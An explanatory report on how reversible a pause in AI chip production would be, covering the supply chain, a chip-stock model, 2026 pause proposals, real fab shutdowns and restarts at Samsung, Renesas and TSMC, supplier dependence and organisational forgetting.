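# Pausing AI chip and compute production: how reversible it is and what a restart costs

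## What can be paused, and what makes a pause reversible

AI companies train their most capable systems, called frontier models, on AI chips. These are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these chips, and a frontier training run keeps them busy for months, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book in favour of a worldwide shutdown. Very few firms can make AI chips, so people who want to slow or stop frontier AI have often focused on the hardware. A government could stop factories from making more AI chips, or it could let production continue and restrict what owners do with the chips they already have.

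A pause may prove to be a mistake, or it may achieve its purpose and end. Either way, the paused work has to be restarted, and how hard that is varies greatly. A company can resume a training run in a suspended data centre with little more than a decision, but a chip factory that has lost its engineers and machines is much harder to restart. This difference matters because the danger from AI is uncertain, so a government that acts early acts on poor information and may want to change its mind. But a pause that anyone can undo in a week may also be abandoned too soon.

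A pause can be a halt, in which output of the product falls to zero, or a slowdown, in which output continues at a reduced rate.

### From lithography machine to training run

AI chips are made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to project circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes these machines, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Three Berkeley professors write in Mint that one machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML buys its mirrors from a single supplier, the German optics firm Zeiss. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML took in €4.1 billion from 17 EUV systems, or about €240 million each, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter,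 vows to expand capacity* (2026).

The machines go to wafer factories, or fabs. Nvidia designs its chips but has other companies make them, mainly Taiwan's TSMC. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory of how to enforce AI agreements, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one component. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS that no rival matches in scale or yield (the share of parts that work).

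A finished AI chip needs all of these parts, so a halt at any one of them stops the finished product. If a government stopped only the packaging plants, processors and memory could pile up in storage, ready for the industry to assemble when the ban ended. Stopping the fab would leave no such stockpile. A ban on new lithography machines would take longest to show any effect, because fabs would keep printing with the machines they have, and it would mainly prevent them from expanding.

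Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro build Nvidia's chips into servers. Governments already use export rules to intervene at this stage. In November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its controls, according to a Financial Times story in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. This halted deliveries to those countries without requiring any factory to stop making chips.

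Servers end up in data centres, which are less tightly concentrated than the earlier steps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but the individual facilities it had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. A pause at this step usually means a ban on new buildings. New York adopted one in July 2026, for up to a year, as reported in Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

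The last step is the training run, which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta carry out. Pausing it does not idle any factories. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

The pauses that look easiest to enforce stop the machinery that is hardest to restart. A pause on training takes effect at once and a developer can lift it at once, but an enforcer has to monitor a great many chips in many places. A pause on manufacture involves only a handful of plants, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten judge that halting the production of new chips is technically feasible, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. They expect enforcement to fail first in the search for hidden data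 centres, as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

### Five states of a production line

An order to halt production fixes the output of a factory at zero. It does not settle what happens to the factory. It helps to think of a ladder with five rungs:

1. Full output: the line makes as many chips as it normally can.
2. Slowdown: the line runs at a reduced rate, with staff and suppliers still at work.
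3. Halt with warm capacity: the line makes nothing, but the owner keeps the plant powered, staffed and maintained so that it can return to full output quickly.
4. Cold shutdown: the owner powers the plant down and releases the staff, and leaves the equipment in place.
5. Dismantling: someone removes or destroys the equipment, and a restart means rebuilding.

The third, fourth and fifth rungs all count as a halt, and a monitor who checks only for finished chips could not tell them apart. Moving down the ladder is easier than moving up. A warm plant earns nothing from the forbidden product but still has to pay for wages and electricity, so if its funding stops, it will slide towards a cold shutdown even if nobody chose that. Firms in the supply chain can also be on different rungs. TSMC could keep a fab warm while a small supplier of an essential part closed for good, and the fab would then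 be less ready to restart than it looked.

A pause is more reversible when restarting takes less time, costs less money and recovers more of the original capacity. Restart time is the number of months between the decision to resume and the return of normal output, and restart cost is the money spent over those months. Some capacity may be lost permanently, because some machines may never work properly again and some suppliers may not reopen.

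Restart time, recovered capacity and cost can vary independently. One production line might restart within three months but reach only 70 per cent of its old capacity, while another might recover fully, but only after two years and at ruinous expense. Which counts as "more reversible" depends on what the pause was for and who is judging. A government worried about falling behind a rival will care most about time, while a factory owner with no promise of compensation will care most about cost.

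"Normal output" also needs a baseline, and the choice matters in a growing industry. International Business Times Australia reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity for 2028 by 30 per cent and was looking for ways to go further. If a halt began at the end of 2026 and ASML resumed two years later at its old rate, it would have recovered its former capacity but missed the planned growth. It is clearer to measure recovery against output before the halt and count the missing growth as a separate loss.

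Dismantling the AI-chip supply chain is the extreme case. If Anyone Builds It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate it. The page presents this as good news, because a country outside an agreement could not easily build a secret chain. But anyone who destroyed the chain and later wanted it back would face the same difficulty. They would presumably be faster than a newcomer because they could draw on existing designs and experienced people, at least while those people stayed in the industry. For advocates who want a slow restart, this difficulty is a reason to favor dismantling.

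### New chips and installed chips

A production halt stops the arrival of new chips. It does nothing to the millions already in data centres, which go on working until they fail or their owners retire them. A simple equation keeps the two apart. Let S be the installed stock of AI chips, P the number of new chips that arrive in a year, and d the fraction of the stock that drops out of use each year. Then

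S(next year) = (1 − d)S + P

In an illustrative case, the stock starts at 100, full output is 50 a year and d = 0.2, so a chip lasts five years on average. During a halt, P is zero and the stock falls to 80 after one year and 64 after two. At half output, P is 25 and the stock rises to 105 and then 109. At full output, it rises to 130 and then 154. The table extends these paths to a third year, when everyone is allowed to produce at the full rate again.

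| Path | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full output throughout | 100 | 130 | 154 | 173 |
| Two years at half output, then full output | 100 | 105 | 109 | 137 |
| Two years of halt, then full output at once | 100 | 80 | 64 | 101 |
| Two years of halt, then a year to restart | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 |

In this example, halving production still leaves more chips installed at the end than at the beginning. Of the 100 chips installed at the start, 20 drop out in the first year, and a line at half speed makes 25 new ones. The stock would begin to decline only if output fell below 20 a year, or 40 per cent of the full rate. This matters to anyone who thinks the danger lies in the total amount of compute in the world.

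The last two rows show the effect of restart time. Both lines stopped for two years and received permission to resume on the same day. One could start at once, perhaps because its owner had kept it warm, and the stock recovers to 101 by the end of the third year. The other needs a year to restart, so its pause in effect lasts three years, although the government ordered only two, and the stock falls to 51 before any new chips arrive. With the slowed line, the stock is at 137 by then.

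If the factory recovers in full, the shortfall in the stock eventually fades. At constant full output the stock tends towards P/d, here 250, wherever it starts, and the gap between two paths with the same output shrinks by a fifth each year. The slow restart leaves the stock 122 chips behind the uninterrupted path after three years and about 62 behind after six. But if only 80 per cent of the line ever comes back, the stock tends towards 200 instead of 250 until somebody builds new plant.

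The model is crude because it counts all chips as equal, though a new chip does much more than a five-year-old one, and because it holds d fixed. Owners who could not buy replacements would probably keep their old chips running longer, which would lower d and weaken the halt. At d = 0.1, two years without production would leave 81 chips instead of 64. A government could also raise d deliberately. The "hardwired pause" that the Berkeley professors propose in Mint would do this by phasing out existing chips that can train frontier models.

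None of this works unless someone knows where the existing chips are. The Berkeley professors concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of them. In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 4.5 million chips have no named owner. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of these to China as a whole, and the other 3.4 million are spread over smaller companies and unknown holders. If the flow of new chips is controlled, this search is needed only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can leak out afterwards.

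### Overhang

How much AI a developer can build depends on effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms can improve even while chip production is paused. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that, if research continues, smaller and smaller numbers of chips will pose a serious threat.

This produces an overhang, which is capability that developers could reach quickly once a restriction ends because chips or algorithms improved while it was in force. Suppose that in the example above better algorithms double the work each chip can do over two years. After a two-year production halt, the remaining 64 chips do what 128 did before, so effective compute has risen by more than a quarter even though a third of the chips are gone. If the government had instead paused frontier training and left the factories running, there would be 154 chips doing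 the work of 308, all available for training on the day the pause ended.

A slow restart therefore gives only limited protection, because a closed factory delays new chips but not the use of existing chips and ideas. The size of an overhang is hard to predict, and depends largely on whether researchers can keep improving algorithms when they have few chips for testing or are not allowed to test. *If Anyone Builds It* treats algorithmic progress as mainly a product of scarce human skill, and therefore calls for legal limits on the research as well as on chips.

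### Who has asked for a pause in 2026

Most of the calls made in 2026 to pause or slow AI concern data centres or AI development, not chip factories. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would impose a federal moratorium on AI data centres and ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without safeguards (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026).

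A second bill followed in September. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. The summary mentions export controls as a tool of foreign policy but no halt to chip production. Sanders repeated the demand for a pause on the Senate floor on 2 December, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical*.

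Company leaders have asked for less than a pause in chip production. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI development to slow and the government to have the power to halt dangerous models. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* reports that President Trump dismissed the risks in September and said the United States must keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China. The proposals to pause chip production come from outside government and the industry. They include the hardwired pause and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would halt production at any fab that monitors cannot track.

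As of early December 2026, no government appears to have ordered a halt to the production of AI chips. Existing orders apply to later stages of the supply chain. New York's order covers buildings. The US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November, which led to Nvidia's shipping freeze, requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Evidence about what it takes to restart a chip factory therefore has to come from factories that stopped for other reasons.

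## How a chip factory is stopped and restarted

Power cuts, fires, earthquakes and labour disputes have all interrupted chip production, and the affected companies have published figures on their recovery. They all wanted to restart as soon as possible, because chip makers run their fabs day and night and try hard to avoid stopping.

### Why fabs run day and night

One reason is that an owner saves little by sending the workers home. Labour makes up less than 10 per cent of costs in American fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers, according to figures from Brown and Linden (2005) quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern's essay on the fragility of the chip industry. Much of the rest pays for buildings and machines, and a €240 million lithography machine loses value even when idle.

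The other reason is the unfinished wafers. A wafer goes through up to 1,000 steps over several months, the consultant Pareekh Jain says in Business Today's *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop*. Machines coat it, print a pattern on it, then etch, clean and polish it, and repeat much of this for the next layer. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and needs 90 days to finish each one has 90,000 unfinished wafers at any moment. If the power fails, the fab can lose many of them at once.

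With so many steps, tiny errors matter. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, a chip survives N steps with probability p^N. Over 1,000 steps, a success rate of 99.99 per cent at each step leaves about 90 per cent of chips working, while a rate of 99.9 per cent leaves 37 per cent.

Fabs keep errors this rare by holding conditions constant. Filters clean the air continuously, and the site purifies its own water. Chemicals have to be just as pure. In 2019, a contaminated batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, cost TSMC about $550 million in quarterly revenue, according to Business Today. Contaminated materials also disrupted the flash-memory plants that Kioxia and Western Digital share in Japan in early 2022.

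Machines drift when they stand idle. Residue inside a chamber can absorb moisture or flake off, and parts that cool down may not return to exactly the same position. In normal production, engineers catch drift early because they measure wafers all the time, but an idle machine produces no wafers to measure.

A fab can therefore lose far more output than the length of a stoppage suggests. In December 2010 the voltage at a flash-memory fab run by Toshiba and SanDisk dipped for about 0.07 seconds. According to Gwern, the plant needed two days to return to full operation but lost 20 per cent of the quarter's production, or about 18 days' worth. Ruined wafers presumably account for most of the difference.

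### Stopping in good order

Samsung prepared for an orderly stop in May 2026, when its unions planned an 18-day walkout over bonuses. Fabs are highly automated but still need people for quality checks. The analyst Arun Mampazhy told Business Today that a one-day labour action in April had reportedly cut output from Samsung's foundry, which makes chips for other companies, by 58 per cent during the affected shift, and memory output by 18 per cent.

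The first step in stopping a chip factory is to feed in fewer new wafers. Officials said Samsung had to limit wafer input and favour high-margin products such as high-bandwidth memory, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics considers scaling down chip production to brace for strike impact* (2026).

Next, the fab must finish, hold or scrap the wafers already in process. Holding them is awkward because some steps must follow each other within hours, before a freshly cleaned surface reacts with the air. Staff therefore try to bring each batch to a safe stopping point and seal it in a container. The Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside* reports that Samsung was removing 360,000 wafers from its lines, and the same paper's *Customers Could Be Lost* mentions about 15,000 containers at the company's Pyeongtaek memory line. A standard container holds 25 wafers,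 so the two figures are consistent.

Whether a fab finishes, holds or scraps its unfinished wafers affects when a pause interrupts supply and for how long. Suppose a government bans starting new wafers for one year from 1 January, and a wafer takes three months to make. If the fab may finish the wafers it has started, they keep coming out until the end of March, and the next ones appear in April of the following year at the earliest. The supply gap lasts 12 months, but it starts and ends three months later than the ban. If the fab has to scrap its unfinished wafers, output stops at once and the gap lasts 15 months. Holding them would stop output at once and keep the gap to 12 months, but only if the wafers survive a year in storage. Someone would also have to guard the stockpile of half-made chips.

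Once the wafers are out, engineers pump out the process gases, many of which are toxic, corrosive or flammable, and flush the pipes and chambers with nitrogen. They then either leave each machine on standby, with its pumps, heaters and controls running, or switch it off completely, which saves power but makes it slower to restart. Samsung had reportedly placed lithography, etching and cleaning equipment on standby by mid-May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*. Some lines began a "warm-down" the day before the planned walkout, according to Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026).

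A stopped fab still needs staff. A South Korean court ruled that safety systems and work to protect wafers had to continue at their usual level during a strike at Samsung, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action*. Samsung claimed that this required 7,000 people, but critics argued that the number could be lower, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 43,000 workers, over half of the chip division, had signed up for the walkout, so 7,000 people would be roughly a tenth of the division's workforce.

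Samsung settled with its workers, and the strike did not take place. Forecasts of the losses had ranged from 10 trillion to 43 trillion won, partly because the forecasters counted different things. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a Korean press report that a full shutdown was highly unlikely. Samsung's preparations are good evidence of how a company stops a fab, but it is unknown how well the fabs would have restarted.

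### Idle EUV machines and a fab kept warm for years

EUV machines are probably the hardest machines to leave idle. They make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and they steer it with mirrors in a vacuum because air absorbs light of this wavelength. While a machine is idle, staff have to protect its optics from contamination and keep temperatures steady. When it restarts, engineers have to check that each layer it prints still lines up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

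TSMC's stoppages give some evidence about restarts, but they lasted only days. Its EUV machines survived the April 2024 earthquake undamaged, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. But industry sources in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* say that lithography machines take longer to calibrate than other equipment because fabs need suppliers to help with specialised tools. An EUV machine left idle for two years would presumably need at least as much help from its supplier, ASML.

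One way to keep a fab warm for years without making anything to sell would be to run test wafers through the whole line, measure them and destroy them. The machines would do much the same work as in normal production, and engineers would notice drift and stay in practice. This would be expensive, and an inspector would have to check that the fab destroyed every wafer. How long the fab could keep this up would depend mainly on money, spare parts and whether the engineers stayed. An owner who left the machines idle instead would save on materials but might not discover some faults until the restart. Fabs that have stood idle for years are a better guide to that risk than stoppages of a few weeks.

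### Starting again

To restart, a fab first needs stable power, pure water, clean gases and working exhaust systems before anyone can turn on the production machines. Staff then clean the clean room and count the particles in its air to certify that it meets its standard. This is mostly a check if the air system ran throughout the halt, but it can be a large job after a cold shutdown or a fire.

The next step is requalification, which tests whether a stopped machine or process again makes chips within specification. Engineers start each machine, calibrate it and often run fresh or half-processed test wafers through it. Mampazhy says they check the results before running production wafers. A line can run only as fast as its slowest step, so a few unavailable machines can hold back hundreds of others.

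The fab then runs its first production batches. Some faults show up only in finished circuits, months after the wafer entered the fab, so engineers may have to fix a problem and wait again to see whether the fix worked. Finished wafers go on to packaging and final testing. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory during packaging, so the memory factories have to be ready too.

The restart time is therefore a sum:

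restart time = requalification + production cycle + packaging and test + climb to normal yield

Danish Faruqui, chief executive of the consultancy Fab Economics, estimates in Business Today that a leading-edge 3-nanometre line would take four to six weeks to return to full high-volume production after a seven-day strike, compared with two weeks for an older 28-nanometre line. His estimate appears to cover both the first and the last term. SamMobile, a technology site, gives a production cycle of two to three months for non-memory chips in general, and a leading-edge chip is likely to be at the upper end of that range or beyond it because it needs more steps. The four weeks for packaging and test in the table are an assumption.

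| Term | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requalification and climb to normal yield | 4–6 | Faruqui's estimate for 3 nanometres |
| Production cycle | 9–13 | Two to three months |
| Packaging and test | 4 | Assumption |
| Total | 17–23 | Sum of the above |

On these figures, a leading-edge line that starts empty would take about four to five months to return to normal shipments. The first chips would ship somewhat sooner, because the fab can start production before every machine is ready. The one-year restart in the earlier chip-stock example therefore assumes much more damage than a short, orderly stop would cause.

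The production cycle takes up most of the total time, but the fab can avoid much of it if usable wafers are still in the line. Wafers that were nearly finished when the fab stopped can ship soon after it restarts. An owner therefore has good reason to hold wafers in the line if they expect a short pause, but would do better to finish them if they expect a long one.

### What happened at Austin, Naka and TSMC

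In February 2021 a winter storm destabilised the Texas power grid, and Samsung had to shut its fab in Austin. Fortune (2021) reported on 17 February that the company had received notice and said it had protected its equipment and wafers. Power returned on 20 February, but Samsung said on 30 March that operations had come close to normal only the week before, according to KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. SamMobile reports that the fab was at 90 per cent of capacity by the end of March and reached full capacity later.

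Despite the advance notice, the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers, Samsung's Han Seung-hoon told investors (ChannelNews, *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*). He also said that the warning had given the company time to prepare and that it had recovered sooner than expected. A short warning helps, but it is not enough to empty the production line, because wafers spend months in it.

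The Austin fab makes chips at 11 to 65 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's S2 Fab Shutdown in Texas*, so it is not a leading-edge fab. Faruqui expects a 3-nanometre line to take two to three times as long to recover as a 28-nanometre one. If the same ratio applied, a leading-edge fab would take ten weeks or more to get from the return of power to near-normal output, compared with roughly five in Austin. This is a rough guess because it rests on one consultant's estimate for a different kind of stoppage.

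A month after the Texas storm, a plating machine caught fire at the Naka factory of the Japanese chip maker Renesas. The fire burned 11 machines, or 2 per cent of those in the building, and about 5 per cent of one floor's clean room, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). It also damaged the water supply and air conditioning. The fire did not reach the second floor, but all production in the building stopped because the two floors work as a single line.

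Renesas later found 12 more affected machines, but about three-quarters of the wafers in process were still usable, according to its *UPDATE 4* (2021). Workers reinforced beams, cleared soot and obtained new filters. Production restarted on 17 April, within the company's one-month target, but at just under 10 per cent of capacity. Renesas hoped to reach 100 per cent by the end of May, according to its *UPDATE 6* (2021).

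Renesas missed that target by more than three weeks. At the end of May the building was at 88 per cent of capacity, and the last machine it needed, a wafer polisher, had only arrived on 27 May (Renesas, 2021). The company expected starting up that machine to take until mid-June. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) reported that full capacity returned on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, and that the company expected normal shipments around the third week of July. Shipments could return to normal within about a month of full capacity because capacity had been rising since April and many half-made wafers had survived.

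TSMC recovered much faster from two earthquakes. TSMC (2024) told investors that after the first, on 3 April 2024, more than 70 per cent of its machines were working again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It credited its experience and regular disaster drills. The fabs had not lost power, and their buildings and most important machines were undamaged. Output can take longer to return to normal than the machines do. The day after the earthquake, some lines still needed more time, according to The Edge Malaysia.

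The second earthquake struck on 21 January 2025. TSMC returned to normal production within a few days, TrendForce (2025) reports, but it had to scrap wafers again. TSMC (2025) did not say how many. Unconfirmed reports put the number at 10,000 to 20,000, according to TechPowerUp's *Around 20,000 TSMC Wafers Reported Damaged by Earthquake* (2025).

| Stoppage | Return to normal | Wafers lost | Reported cost | Source for cost |
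|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Austin, 2021 | About five weeks after power returned | About 71,000 affected | 300–400 billion won | ChannelNews |
| Renesas Naka, 2021 | 97 days to full capacity, about four months to normal shipments | About a quarter of those in process | About 13 billion yen a month in revenue, plus repairs | Renesas |
| TSMC, April 2024 | Three days for all machines | No figure | About NT$3 billion after insurance | TSMC |
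| TSMC, January 2025 | A few days | 10,000–20,000, unconfirmed | About NT$5.3 billion after insurance | TSMC |

The costs are not directly comparable because Renesas counted lost revenue, while TSMC counted losses after insurance. But a quick recovery can still be expensive. TSMC recovered within days of both earthquakes, and it lost more money in the second even though that earthquake was weaker.

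### From short stops to a long halt

All of these stoppages were short. The companies kept their staff, their suppliers were still in business and their customers were waiting. Renesas had help from equipment makers, construction firms and customers, and it secured 17 replacement machines in April. After a halt of several years, some of those firms might have closed or moved on to other work, so a long halt should normally cost more to undo than a short one at the same fab.

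However, damage lengthened some of these recoveries. Renesas spent the first 29 days repairing a burned building and then had to wait for new machines. A fab that stopped on purpose would have neither problem, and it would have time to finish its wafers, which TSMC did not. Of these cases, Austin is probably the closest to a deliberate cold shutdown, since its main problem was the loss of power and water rather than a fire or an earthquake. A leading-edge fab that lost its utilities in an equally short halt would probably take at least as long as Austin to recover.

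This is a minimum for the work of restarting machines, though there could be exceptions. An owner who knows the restart date months ahead can order parts and call back staff in advance, which Samsung and Renesas could not do. With good planning, restarting after a one-year halt might be quicker than a rushed recovery from a storm, at least if the fab had stayed warm.

If every leading-edge fab restarted on the same day after a worldwide halt, they would all need the same lithography specialists and spare parts at once, a problem none of these companies faced. Some would have to wait, and no other fab could make their chips in the meantime. Renesas could make about two-thirds of the affected products elsewhere, in its own factories or at other firms, and it was competing with few other damaged fabs for help. Governments could shorten the wait by letting suppliers and their service teams return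 to work before the ban on chips ended.

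## What is lost in a long halt: suppliers, staff and know-how

After a halt of several years, a chip maker might have working machines but nobody to service them, or no supplier for a necessary part. The losses would be greatest if the halt covered every advanced chip, because orders for phone and laptop processors would no longer keep the same firms in business.

### ASML and its only source of mirrors

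ASML can build only as many lithography machines as Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's chip-equipment arm, can supply with optics. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, the two companies have an exclusive arrangement, and ASML would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not make optics for a long time.

Zeiss SMT depends on ASML almost as heavily. ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods from it in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, and Zeiss SMT's revenue in the year to September 2025 was €5.055 billion. The accounting years do not match exactly, but ASML evidently provides more than four-fifths of Zeiss SMT's revenue. Some of these goods are for older machines that do not use EUV, so a ban on EUV machines alone would leave Zeiss SMT with part of its business.

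Replacing Zeiss SMT would take years. Only two sites in the world, Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany, can build the optical columns for ASML's machines. At Oberkochen, Zeiss broke ground on an expansion in 2022 and moved staff into the first completed building four years later. Mirrors for the newest machines, called High-NA, need months of machining. Zeiss checks them in a purpose-built vacuum chamber that weighs more than 150 tons and has over 100,000 parts. In Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*, the head of Zeiss SMT, Andreas Pecher, credits these optics to more than 25 years of perseverance. Anyone rebuilding the business from its drawings and with its former staff would not need another 25 years, but would still have to build the chamber before approving a mirror.

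Zeiss SMT would probably survive a short halt, because ASML has strong reasons to support it and already finances its growth. At the end of 2025, ASML had lent it €1.91 billion and paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics. The loans for new plant are interest-free, and the quarterly repayments vary with Zeiss SMT's revenue, so they should shrink if a halt cut its sales. ASML also held €13.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to fund its research and development at the 2025 rate of €4.7 billion a year for nearly three years if it had no income and no other expenses.

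Smaller firms have less protection. ASML says it has 5,100 suppliers, and many parts have only one source. heise online's *Lithography systems* names the German firm Trumpf alongside Zeiss as a supplier on which ASML's growth depends. Suppose 100 firms each make a part nobody else makes, and each has a 99 per cent chance of surviving a halt. If each firm's survival is independent of the others', the chance that all of them survive is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. Production of a part could continue after its maker closed if a customer bought the firm's equipment and rehired its people. ASML also often follows a principle of "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that another firm could learn to make the part fairly quickly, though fabs might have to wait while it did so. A fab that kept its EUV machines could restart without buying new ones, but it would still need spare parts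 and service engineers.

Those engineers are hard to replace. ASML says that people with the expertise it needs are scarce and that other industries typically cannot supply them. Its machines are also becoming more complex, so both new and experienced staff take longer to learn them. In a long halt, many engineers would take other jobs and some would retire. A company that tried to rehire them after three years would have to compete with their new employers, and it would have fewer experienced people to train replacements.

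### A formula for forgetting

A firm can keep its factory and still lose much of its skill. Economists call this organisational forgetting: a firm's stock of production experience shrinks over time unless new production replenishes it. A common model updates the stock every month:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E is experience, q is the number of units the firm made in the previous month, and δ is the share of experience it retains from one month to the next. The cost of making one unit falls with experience:

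c = aE^(−b)

The constant a sets the general level of cost, and b sets how steeply cost falls with experience. On an "80 per cent learning curve", a firm that doubles its experience cuts its unit cost to 80 per cent of the earlier level, which gives b = −log₂(0.8) = 0.322.

Suppose a firm retains 96 per cent of its experience each month (δ = 0.96) and makes nothing for 24 months. It then has 0.96^24, or 38 per cent, of its experience left. Its unit cost is multiplied by 0.38^(−0.322), a rise of about 37 per cent. In a fab, most of this would show up as lower yield. If processing a wafer costs the same as before, a 37 per cent rise in the cost of each working chip corresponds to a fall in yield from 80 to about 58 per cent.

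The penalty fades once production resumes. At a constant output q, experience settles at q/(1−δ), which is 25 months' worth of production when δ = 0.96. A firm that had reached this level before the halt and restarted at full output would have unit costs 17 per cent above the old level one year after restarting and 9 per cent above it after two. In practice its costs would fall more slowly, because a restarting line does not reach full output at once.

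A slowdown does much less damage than a halt because staff keep gaining experience on the line. Two years at half output would raise unit cost by about 13 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a halt. Running test wafers through a warm fab would help for the same reason, if engineers learn as much from wafers they destroy as from wafers they sell.

### How much did Lockheed and the shipyards forget?

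The figure of 0.96 comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, which used Lockheed's records of the labour for each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which makes forgetting easier to detect than in a steady military programme. The hours needed per plane fell to about a sixth of the initial level by the 112th plane and then rose again, which is inconsistent with a pure learning curve.

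Benkard estimated learning and forgetting together. Lockheed may have built more planes because it had become more productive, so he used outside influences on demand and cost, such as world GDP and the price of oil, to isolate the effect of experience. Adding forgetting to the model cut its squared errors by more than three-quarters. He estimated that 61 per cent of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end.

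This rate may be too pessimistic for a fab. Benkard attributes part of the loss to a union contract that let senior workers displace junior ones during layoffs, so one job opening could move as many as ten people. Aircraft workers also repeat some tasks only rarely. On the other hand, Benkard found that the labour needed per plane fell by 35 to 40 per cent with each doubling of experience, compared with 20 per cent in the worked case. With Benkard's learning rates, a two-year halt would raise the labour needed per plane by 84 to 106 per cent.

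Three other economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed aircraft costs at Lockheed's competitor, McDonnell Douglas. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes the three economists' model of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, which included strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes. These disruptions explained the rise in costs well without organisational forgetting. The same approach left a much smaller role for forgetting in the L-1011, though the economists had only a proxy for parts shortages there.

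They also found that costs at both companies rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had stayed at work and filled in on the line. This is encouraging for a halt in which the owner keeps its senior people, but it is weak evidence about one in which they leave. A long halt could also cause parts shortages, so a restarting fab might face higher costs like Lockheed's, whichever explanation of them is right.

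Economists have had a similar dispute about how quickly knowledge was lost at the yards that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, according to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999). In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the yards lost about 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge a month, according to a passage by César Hidalgo quoted in kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used records from the National Archives and controlled for changes in the types of ship the yards built. It found much lower rates, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's corrected rate as 3 to 6 per cent a month.

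The choice of rate matters a great deal over two years. The table applies each one to the 80 per cent learning curve.

| Experience lost per month | Estimate | Experience left after 24 months | Rise in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Thompson's lowest | 100% | None |
| 3% | Thompson, low end according to Hidalgo | 48% | 27% |
| 4% | Benkard | 38% | 37% |
| 6% | Thompson, high end according to Hidalgo | 23% | 61% |
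| 15% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, low end | 2% | 251% |

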